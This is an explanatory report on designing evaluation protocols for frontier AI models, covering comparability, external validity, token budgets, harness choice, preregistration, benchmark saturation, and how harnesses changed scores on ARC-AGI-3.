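# Designing evaluation protocols for frontier AI models: fair comparison, relevance to real use, and the cost of reasoning effort

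## What an evaluation protocol is and what it has to achieve

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare what the models can do. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, while others require the model to write working software, produce a mathematical result or break into a simulated computer network. To get a score, researchers also have to decide how many of the problems to run, what instructions and software the model gets, how long it may work, how many attempts it has and what counts as a correct answer. Those decisions, and the steps that carry them out, make up the evaluation protocol. The same model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark under different protocols.

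*Best Practice* defines an evaluation protocol as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". It includes among these procedures the choice of problems, the format of the prompts, and how evaluators query the model and score its responses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, set out this definition in July 2026.

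### The basic vocabulary

A task, which some evaluators call an "item" or "sample", is one question or problem in a benchmark. A trial is one attempt by one model at one task. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters, often a word or part of one. Developers generally charge by the token, so tokens measure cost as well as length. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one trial.

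A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers or acts, and this working also uses tokens. Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low, high or max, that influences how much working the model writes. More effort generally improves results and raises the price, though the size of the improvement depends on the subject.

A language model by itself produces text. To fix a bug or book a flight, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it prompts and tools, carries out the actions specified in its output, returns the results and repeats the cycle. A model working in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. (An "evaluation harness" is a different thing, the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records trials and adds up the results.) The grader is the program,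 person or other language model that judges whether an answer is right.

### One coding task, from prompt to recorded score

Suppose a model has to fix a website's login code, which lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Anthropic invented this example to illustrate grading, so it has no published results. Realistic settings for the rest of the protocol come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models on five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real-world programming problems.

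An evaluator first chooses which tasks to run. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark and gave all six models the same set. This saved money and prevented differences in task selection from affecting the comparison between models. But they warn that their absolute scores are not directly comparable with published scores on the same benchmarks, because they used smaller task sets and unusually large budgets.

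Next the evaluator copies the website's code into a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run commands without doing damage, and writes the prompt. A prompt that gives too little information can make the task unfair. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done at a computer's command line, that found a task asking for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent could write a correct script and still fail. The evaluator must also decide whether to allow internet access, because a model with a browser may look up the benchmark's answers.

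The evaluator then picks a version of the model, a company to serve it (the same model can perform differently from one provider to another) and a level of reasoning effort. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning each time the harness called the model.

The trial starts when the harness sends the prompt. The model reasons, then requests the file containing the login code, which the harness returns. The model finds the missing check, edits the file, runs the project's tests, reads an error message and edits again. All of this uses up the budget, which in this study counted what the model read as well as what it wrote. Here the evaluator has to choose the harness and its tools. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout, with two tools for programming tasks, a command line and Python.

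A long trial can outgrow the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, so the evaluator has to decide what happens when it does. In this study, once the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and the harness replaced the earlier steps with it, a technique called compaction. Without compaction, the size of the window would have limited how long the model could usefully work, whatever the official budget was.

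The evaluator must decide in advance whether a trial ends when the model submits a fix. Many evaluations allow only one submission. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 within a cap of 30 million tokens per trial, and they ran two versions of the rule. In one version, the harness told the model whether each submission was correct and ended the trial at the first success, which is much like letting a programmer check every attempt against a reliable set of tests. In the other, the harness told the model only that its answer had been saved, so the model had to judge for itself when to stop, more like a programmer without such tests.

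The next step is to grade the fix. For the login flaw, Anthropic's example uses two automatic tests, which check that the site rejects an empty password and a missing value. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has a stricter rule. The fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before. An evaluator can also add other graders, such as a second language model that rates the quality of the code against a written rubric or a program that scans it for security faults. The evaluator then decides whether the fix must satisfy every grader or only reach a combined score. A clumsy patch that fixes the flaw would pass the two automatic tests but could fail with the added graders.

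A model's output varies from run to run, so one trial isn't enough for a score. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each feedback rule. Suppose the model fixes the login flaw in three of the five trials. The task scores 0.6 if the evaluator averages the trials, 1 if any success counts as solving it, and 0 if every trial must succeed. All three scores are accurate summaries of the same trials. The evaluator also has to save the full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all the settings above, so that anyone can interpret the score later.

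### Why the protocol counts for more than it used to

Early tests of language models mostly consisted of giving the model a prompt and checking its response. Protocols mattered then too, since the wording of a question or the method of extracting the answer could change a score. But the model had little budget to use and no environment to explore. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) uses the term "operational context" for the background conditions of a test: how the evaluator accesses the model, its settings, its tools, its budget and the hardware. Most of these conditions take little to specify for a multiple-choice question, but they make up most of the experiment when testing an agent.

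Agents work over many steps, and each step affects the next. An early mistake can therefore spread through the rest of the trial, but an agent with enough tokens left may notice and undo it. So the score depends partly on the token budget the evaluator sets. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by giving models between ten and a thousand times the usual budget. Scores on Terminal-Bench, the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam kept rising well past the point where published evaluations typically stop. The gains were weaker on some other benchmarks, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Still, a model that fails at the usual budget might have solved the problem with more tokens.

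The Network's guidance is narrower than this. It covers automated tests on existing benchmarks and excludes agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them too. Its definition of a protocol extends easily to agents, and the US draft on which the Network built already applies it to them. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), praised that draft for covering the harness, the agent's budget of tokens, time and money, and the stopping conditions.

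### Comparability, external validity and cost control

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network took three principles for designing a protocol from the draft.

Comparability means that a difference between two scores should reflect the models and not how they were tested. The Network distinguishes between grading and the conditions under which models produce their answers. Grading should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model. Answering conditions are harder to settle, because the same prompt may suit one model badly, and that model's score then shows little about what it could do with a better prompt. According to the Network, how strictly to standardize these conditions depends on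 what the evaluator wants to learn.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. If a company wants to know how a model will do in customer service, the test's prompts, style of interaction and task difficulty should resemble those of real customer service.

Cost control means weighing thoroughness against money, computing power and staff time. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 100 tasks, ten times each, with up to 30 million tokens per trial. That is 6,000 trials and a ceiling of 180 billion tokens. Actual use will have been lower, since a trial could end early when the model succeeded or began to repeat itself, but few outside evaluators could plan for even a fraction of that ceiling. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

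The NIST draft also had a fourth principle, performance optimization, which appears in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. The Network treats this as a separate stage called capability elicitation. The Princeton researchers wanted a fifth principle, reliability, because an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time may still fail on any given attempt. Neither addition resolves the basic difficulty that the three principles are in tension with each other.

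Comparability and external validity can conflict. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models is the better programmer might run both in the same plain harness, with only a command line. This removes differences between tools from the comparison, but hardly anyone works that way. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI through applications built on models. A programmer may use one model inside its developer's own coding tool and the other inside a rival's, and Anthropic has found that harness design has a substantial effect on long coding jobs. Testing each model in its own tool is closer to real use, but a gap between the scores could then come from the model or from the tool.

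Realistic tests are also more expensive to run. McFadyen and colleagues' paper includes a test called The Last Ones, a simulated network in which the model has to work through 32 milestones of an attack, with a cap of 100 million tokens per trial. The usual published limit for a question from Humanity's Last Exam is about 64,000 tokens, so an evaluator could put more than 1,500 exam questions to the same model with the tokens used in one full-length run of the attack. The attack is much closer to what a security agency worries about, but it is a single scenario, and luck can greatly affect the results of a handful of runs.

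Limiting cost can also distort a comparison. Two models might each solve 30 of 100 tasks at low effort with a small token budget, leading the evaluator to report a tie. With ten times the tokens, one might solve 35 and the other 60, a difference the low-budget test would not reveal. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. The low-budget test is fair in the narrow sense that both models had the same budget. It would be useful to a buyer who can afford only that budget, but it would mislead a government trying to find out what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

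## Deciding what claim the score must support

A score is evidence for a claim, such as "model A is the better programmer" or "this model could not help an amateur break into a bank". An evaluator should write down the claim before choosing tasks, tools or budgets, because the same protocol can give good evidence for one claim and almost none for another. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science starts its guidance with purpose. In *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for planning evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain that many evaluators start by deciding what to measure and never say why. The protocol separates a project's goal, such as choosing a supplier, from its technical objective, such as estimating the share of tasks a model solves, accurate to within a few percentage points.

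### Four purposes

To rank models, an evaluator needs their order to be right. The scores can all be too low, provided the test lowers them all about equally. The ranking can be wrong if a test condition favours one model, such as a prompt format that only one developer used in training.

Safety testing usually needs to measure the most a model can do. A government or developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that should trigger protective action, and then needs to know whether the model reaches it. A model that fails under default settings might still reach it, since an attacker could write better prompts or add tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such improvements raised performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power.

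"The most a model can do" also depends on who is using it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models requires signatories to minimize under-elicitation and match their methods to the abilities of likely misusers. If the worry is inexperienced attackers, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems.

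A buyer wants to predict how a model will do in one workplace. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how organizations can build assessments around their own goals. Those goals also affect how the score should be calculated. In the Network's example, an employer afraid of missing strong candidates should score hiring software differently from an employer who mainly wants to filter out weak ones.

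Tracking progress over time requires a fixed protocol, because otherwise a rise in scores could come from a better harness rather than a better model. But a fixed protocol becomes outdated, and a harness built around an old model's weaknesses may limit a new model's performance. An evaluator who updates the protocol can rerun some older models under the new version to link the two sets of results.

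| Purpose | What to hold fixed | What to let vary | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Tasks, grading, budget and number of trials; usually prompts and harness too | The model | Crediting a model with an advantage that came from the test |
| Finding the most a model can do | Tasks, grading, the threshold, and the skills and resources of the user of concern | Prompts, tools, harness and settings, adapted to each model | Missing an ability that such a user could bring out |
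| Predicting results for a particular user | That user's kind of work, tools, budget and standard of success | Only what the user could change, such as the model | Reporting a result that the user will not get |
| Tracking progress over time | The whole protocol, from one date to the next | The models, as new ones appear | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in ability |

Some evaluations serve two purposes, so the evaluator must avoid both errors. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This is a ranking used to support a safety claim. A team that tuned its prompts only for the old model could make the new one look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

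### Which parts of the protocol must be uniform

The Network's rule that grading should be the same for every model applies to all four purposes. If one grader accepts clumsy code and another rejects it, a gap between two models' scores may come entirely from the graders. Evaluators may need to refine a rubric after reading early answers, but if they do, they should regrade every model's answers with the final version.

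The conditions under which models generate their answers should depend on the claim the score must support. To rank models, the evaluator might give them all the same prompt. To test whether a model crosses a safety threshold, the evaluator might use the prompt that works best for that model. A company predicting its own results should use the prompts its staff actually write, including careless ones.

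The choice of summary statistic can also depend on the purpose, even if each answer is graded the same way. The Network suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. An evaluator can calculate both from the same graded trials if the trial conditions suit both claims.

### Defining the construct

A construct is the ability that an evaluator wants to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they use a benchmark score as a proxy. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that people care much more about whether a model can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular maths benchmark, because the ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim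 about the ability.

A narrow definition makes a claim easier to support. The Network's example is "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions", which claims much less than "scientific ability". Two scores reported under the same broad label may have almost nothing in common. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmark Comparability*, surveyed benchmarks of "reasoning" and found that the word covered logical deduction, school arithmetic, searching long documents and operating websites.

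One remedy is to use several benchmarks for the same construct. Kearns argues that many flawed measurements can together give a better estimate than any one of them, though only if their flaws differ. Psychologists check whether a test's scores correlate with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and whether they are distinct from those from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The second check is particularly important for language models because bigger models tend to do better at everything, so scores on two maths benchmarks may correlate simply because both rise with model size. Kearns found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recovered little more than model size.

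*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest review of how well benchmarks meet these standards. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

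Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used tasks taken solely from easily available data. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

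Forty-six of the review's papers were each judged by two reviewers, whose agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Still, the 16% figure for statistical testing is so low that it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and they illustrate them with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that its creators described as useful for probing "informal reasoning". The recommendations, with their verdicts on GSM8K, are:

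- Define the phenomenon. GSM8K does this, though it mixes reading comprehension with logical reasoning, and they would measure the two separately.
- Measure only that phenomenon. Slips in arithmetic can spoil good reasoning, so they would let a model answer with an expression for the grader to calculate.
- Build a representative set of tasks. The problems are varied and people checked them, but rewording some would test whether a model depends on the phrasing.
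- Acknowledge the limits of reused data. GSM8K's creators wrote new problems, so this doesn't arise.
- Prepare for contamination. GSM8K has no secret reserve of problems, and scores dropped significantly when other researchers tried models on similar new ones.
- Compare models statistically. The creators ran the models several times and reported the spread.
- Analyse the errors. The creators didn't, though later researchers did and used the results to improve models.
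- Justify the validity of the benchmark. The creators explained how their problems improved on earlier sets, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general.

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school maths, but a GSM8K score does not prove that a model can reason.

Required answer formats can also make a benchmark measure the wrong thing. Of the benchmarks in the review, 21.1% require a structured format, which can be difficult for a model to produce. Rejecting misformatted answers treats every model alike, but the score then reflects formatting skill as well as the intended ability. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

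### Choosing a benchmark for the construct

After defining the construct, the evaluator can survey existing benchmarks and read some of their tasks, a few of which may be faulty. Coverage is the first thing to check. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't show that the model would be little help in another. Benchmarks borrowed from human exams can have gaps that are easy to miss. The AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use convenient numbers. A high score on it wouldn't predict how well a model calculates with awkward numbers.

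A test can't separate models if they all pass or all fail. In safety work, a test that is too hard also gives no warning that models are getting close to a threshold. The Institute recommends giving partial credit or splitting a hard task into milestones. Human results also help with interpreting scores, since 10% may be poor or excellent depending on what experts get.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to be meaningful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. Its index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when it is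 large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of 0.7 or above).

That count depends heavily on one assumption. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the team calculated the noise as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of tasks. For example, an invented benchmark with 400 tasks would be treated as having 20. If the best model scored 94% and the fifth-best 90%, its index would be 0.80, which counts as highly saturated. With all 400 tasks, the index would be 0.01, and the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant. When the team used the full task counts, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little. The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the ceiling, so models bunched together at 30% can count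 as saturated.

Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more tasks mean less noise. Akhtar and colleagues also report no clear difference between benchmarks with private test questions and those with public ones, but only four of their benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

Whether saturation is a problem depends on what the test is for. A buyer may welcome it, because a valid test that every model passes suggests that any of them can do the job. But saturation makes it impossible to rank the models, and long-running comparisons can't continue once developers stop reporting the old test. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge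 and mathematics on which Indian models have their strongest results. In a safety comparison, a saturated benchmark could make a much more capable model look no more dangerous than its predecessor.

Contamination means that a model saw the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, during training, so its score may reflect memory. Keeping some or all of the questions private reduces the risk. A subtler form of contamination can occur without a leak. Bean and colleagues note that developers who spend years trying to improve on one benchmark end up selecting techniques that suit it. Contamination distorts a ranking most when it affects some models more than others, but it makes scores less useful for predicting results on new work even if every model has seen the same questions.

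### Writing the plan down first

An evaluator who has seen the results can usually find a flattering way to present them. Preregistration means recording the evaluation plan beforehand, ideally in a public archive that dates the entry. Regulators in most countries require this for drug trials, where companies have similar reasons to want favorable results.

The PREP-Eval protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan before collecting any data and, at the end of the last phase, files a report that explains every departure from it. Carro and colleagues want to prevent evaluators from reporting only the benchmarks on which a model did well, naming rivals only when the comparison is favourable, or choosing the metric after seeing which one looks best. In the login example, the same five trials could produce three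 different scores, so the plan should name the scoring rule to keep the evaluator from choosing one after seeing the results.

The plan can leave some details open. The AI Security Institute registers its tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis, and the general form its conclusions will take. For elicitation, it registers the procedure but not the final prompts, since nobody can write the best prompts for a model they haven't tried. The Institute plans ahead largely because testers may have little time with a model before its release. It gets its experiments and even its draft reports reviewed before access begins.

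Critics object that preregistration takes too much work at the start and discourages exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that the work prevents expensive mistakes later, and that evaluators may still explore freely if they label that work as unplanned. They accept that their protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines, purely exploratory studies and routine tests with settled methods. There is still little evidence that preregistration improves AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues illustrate their protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so their argument rests mostly on experience in other fields. If a registration is private, outsiders also cannot check that the evaluator kept to the plan.

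### One model, two protocols

Suppose a company is choosing between two coding assistants, one of which runs on a model called M, while a safety institute tests M for dangerous hacking ability.

The company wants to know which of two assistants will fix more of its routine bugs for no more than $2 per bug. It tests them on 60 bugs that its programmers fixed last month, which are too recent and too private for either model to have seen in training. Each assistant runs as sold, with its safeguards on and at an effort level the company can afford, and gets one attempt per bug. The same tests and the same two reviewers judge every fix, and the reviewers don't know which assistant wrote it. Before starting, the company records which bugs it will use, the price limit, and how large a lead would justify choosing one assistant over the other. If a salesperson later proposes a higher effort setting,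 the company can try it but reports that result separately.

The institute wants to know whether M could guide a moderately skilled criminal through breaking into a corporate network. It chooses tasks from several areas of cybersecurity and adds a long simulated attack with milestones. It asks the developer for a version of M without the usual safeguards, adapts the prompts and tools to M on separate practice tasks, and allows a large budget with 20 attempts per task. It registers in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

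M fixes 33 of the company's 60 bugs and completes the institute's hardest task in 2 of 20 attempts. A 10% success rate would make a coding assistant useless, but it might be enough for an attacker who can easily retry without being noticed. Those two successes may therefore be the institute's most important result. If the institute had allowed only one attempt, as the company did, M would have had about a 90% chance of failing.

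## Choosing the harness, tools and model provider

The company and the institute in the last example would run model M in different harnesses. Every evaluator of agents has to choose a harness, and the choice can change a score by a few points or by most of the scale. The provider that serves the model can also change the score without the evaluator noticing.

### How each part of a harness can change a score

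The instructions, the handling of the model's requests, the record of past steps and the stopping rule can each lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes the full instructions for its test of office work, in which a model prepares business documents from a folder of source files. The prompt lists the installed software and states that there is no internet connection. It also states that each command starts afresh, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next. Without that last detail, a model used to a command line that stays in the same folder between commands could take many steps looking for files in the wrong place.

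The harness then has to identify the model's chosen action from its reply. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, requires the model to make a legal move every turn. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* guide, the benchmark's harness accepts either ordinary text that contains the name of a move or a structured reply with exactly one move. A stricter harness would reject some sensible moves because of their format.

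The choice of tools also affects results. Artificial Analysis provides one tool for running code, plus an image viewer for models that can use it. More tools don't always help. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, read records of agents' trials and found that Gemini models relied heavily on web search, which sometimes led them to drop a correct first answer in favour of conflicting information online.

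If the record of a trial outgrows the context window, the harness can use compaction or delete the oldest steps. It also has to either keep or discard the model's private reasoning from earlier steps. If it discards the reasoning, the model still has a record of its actions, such as opening a door, but not of its reasons for them.

Finally, the harness needs a stopping rule. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 turns and grades only files submitted through a "finish" tool, so a model that does the work but never calls the tool gets no credit. A harness can also lead a model to stop too early. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Terminus-2 is a plain harness that takes a model through planning, execution and completion in sequence, while Codex, a coding product, lets a model keep checking and correcting its work.

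### A standard harness, native harnesses or both

A standard harness lets evaluators compare models with the same prompts, tools and memory, without maintaining a separate setup for each model. But it doesn't suit every model equally. A harness with only a command line favours models that were trained extensively with one, and a harness that discards private reasoning penalizes models that learned to rely on it.

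Testing a model in its native harness measures something closer to the product people use. But it favours developers who can afford to build a good harness and train their models in it, and it makes results harder to reproduce once the developer updates the product. Some models have no obvious native harness, so the evaluator has to use another.

The research organization Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that customizing the harness for each model risks fitting the harness to the test. Running both costs about twice as much as running one, but it shows the evaluator whether the models' ranking changes with the harness.

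On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness made "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points, but that is the more natural reading because the scores are themselves percentages. If a model solved 60% of the tasks, a gain of 11 percentage points would take it to 71%, while a relative gain of 11% would take it to about 67%. These figures are the largest differences found for each model, so two sensible harnesses might differ by less.

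In a much larger comparison, Shi and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own harness, with three trials per task. The project used 226 billion tokens and cost more than $300,000. They then estimated the separate effects of the model and the harness, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, and the best and worst harnesses were 0.087 apart. They concluded that harness design can affect performance but does not substitute for the underlying model's capability.

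That conclusion is sound for the models tested, which ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. No harness in the study could have closed the gap between them. But the ratio of about five to one depends on which models and harnesses were included. Testing only the three strongest models would have narrowed the range between models, and adding a badly made harness would have widened the range between harnesses. The figures are also averages, so a harness that helped one model and hurt another could appear to have little effect. For someone choosing between two leading models, a difference of nearly nine points is large.

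The same team's Harbor-Index shows how this can affect a ranking. It has 82 difficult tasks that remained after an audit by AI and human reviewers, and the team ran nine models on it once in each of two harnesses. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 leads whether each model uses its own harness or both use the standard one, Terminus-2. But a table that compared GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code would put Opus narrowly ahead.

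Six of the nine models had no harness of their own in the study and ran in Claude Code. Three of them did slightly better in Terminus-2, but only by one or two tasks out of 82, which could easily be luck. The difference in cost was clearer, with a full run of Kimi K2.6 costing about $191 in Claude Code and $33 in Terminus-2. Poor caching may explain part of that gap, because it makes the evaluator pay full price for text the model has already processed. Still, a buyer learns little about what a model could do in software designed for it when its "native" harness is a rival's product.

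### The ARC-AGI-3 case

Two defensible harnesses can give the same model very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026 by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

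The foundation initially tested all models with the same system prompt and no custom software, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the harness builder's skill. An experiment with Duke University supported this concern. The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

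In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two general settings of its programming interface, one that retained the reasoning and one that compacted long records. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it already used both settings in its products.

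The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. The two scores came from different sets of games as well as different harnesses, so the comparison does not show which model is better. The article also reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each developer use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he thought tolerable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

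The Schema harness shows why he drew a line. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games with Schema. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raises the total. Even so, one model had now scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games. The 95% score is good evidence that a well-designed system can play them, but part of the credit belongs to its designers.

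By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize had decided to report two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published these scores and costs for the semi-private games:

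| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of effort. It also nearly eliminated the effect of effort on the score. A user testing Astra in the Standard harness would conclude that it needs its maximum setting to do well, but with the adapter even the lowest settings were enough. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, mean little, but a gap of 80 points at low effort is meaningful.

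In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used the higher number, crediting the model with saturating the benchmark "with a 99.9% score". That is about 92 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the older, minimal setup. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is the better comparison, and it is still about 55 points above Sol's score.

The pattern continued in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the Standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The 100% score supports the claim that the model can learn these games and play them at least as efficiently as the human baseline when it has context features that any OpenAI customer can use. This is useful to someone who plans to build on OpenAI's interface, but it isn't evidence that the model is better than one tested without those features. The 70.3% score measures how well the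 model plays when its own visible notes are its main memory. It is the right score to compare with other models' results in the Standard harness, but it would be a poor estimate of what the model can do in OpenAI's products.

The choice of harness even changes which model comes first. Faisal scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in the Standard harness, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Fable 5.2 has 97.72%, presumably with Anthropic's adapter, and is slightly behind Astra. With the adapters, both models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly separate them, though it still can with the Standard harness. The Results page also lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100% in one column, so anyone using it to track progress needs to check which harness produced each number. For this reason, ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to keep results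 separate and clearly labelled.

Neither number is enough to show whether a model has artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize declined to infer general intelligence from Astra's results, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Measuring sensitivity to the harness

An August 2026 proposal would reduce paired results like these to one number, called standard harness sensitivity. The evaluator runs a benchmark twice, once in the model's native harness and once in a standard one, and calculates

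SHS = (N − S) / (N + S),

where N is the native score and S is the standard score. The result is 0 if the harness makes no difference, positive if the model does better in its native harness and negative if it does better in the standard one. The limits are 1, when the model scores nothing in the standard harness, and −1, when it scores nothing in its own.

On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 has a native score (N) of 28.0 and a standard score (S) of 19.5, so its SHS is 8.5 / 47.5, or about 0.18. The native score is about 1.4 times the standard score.

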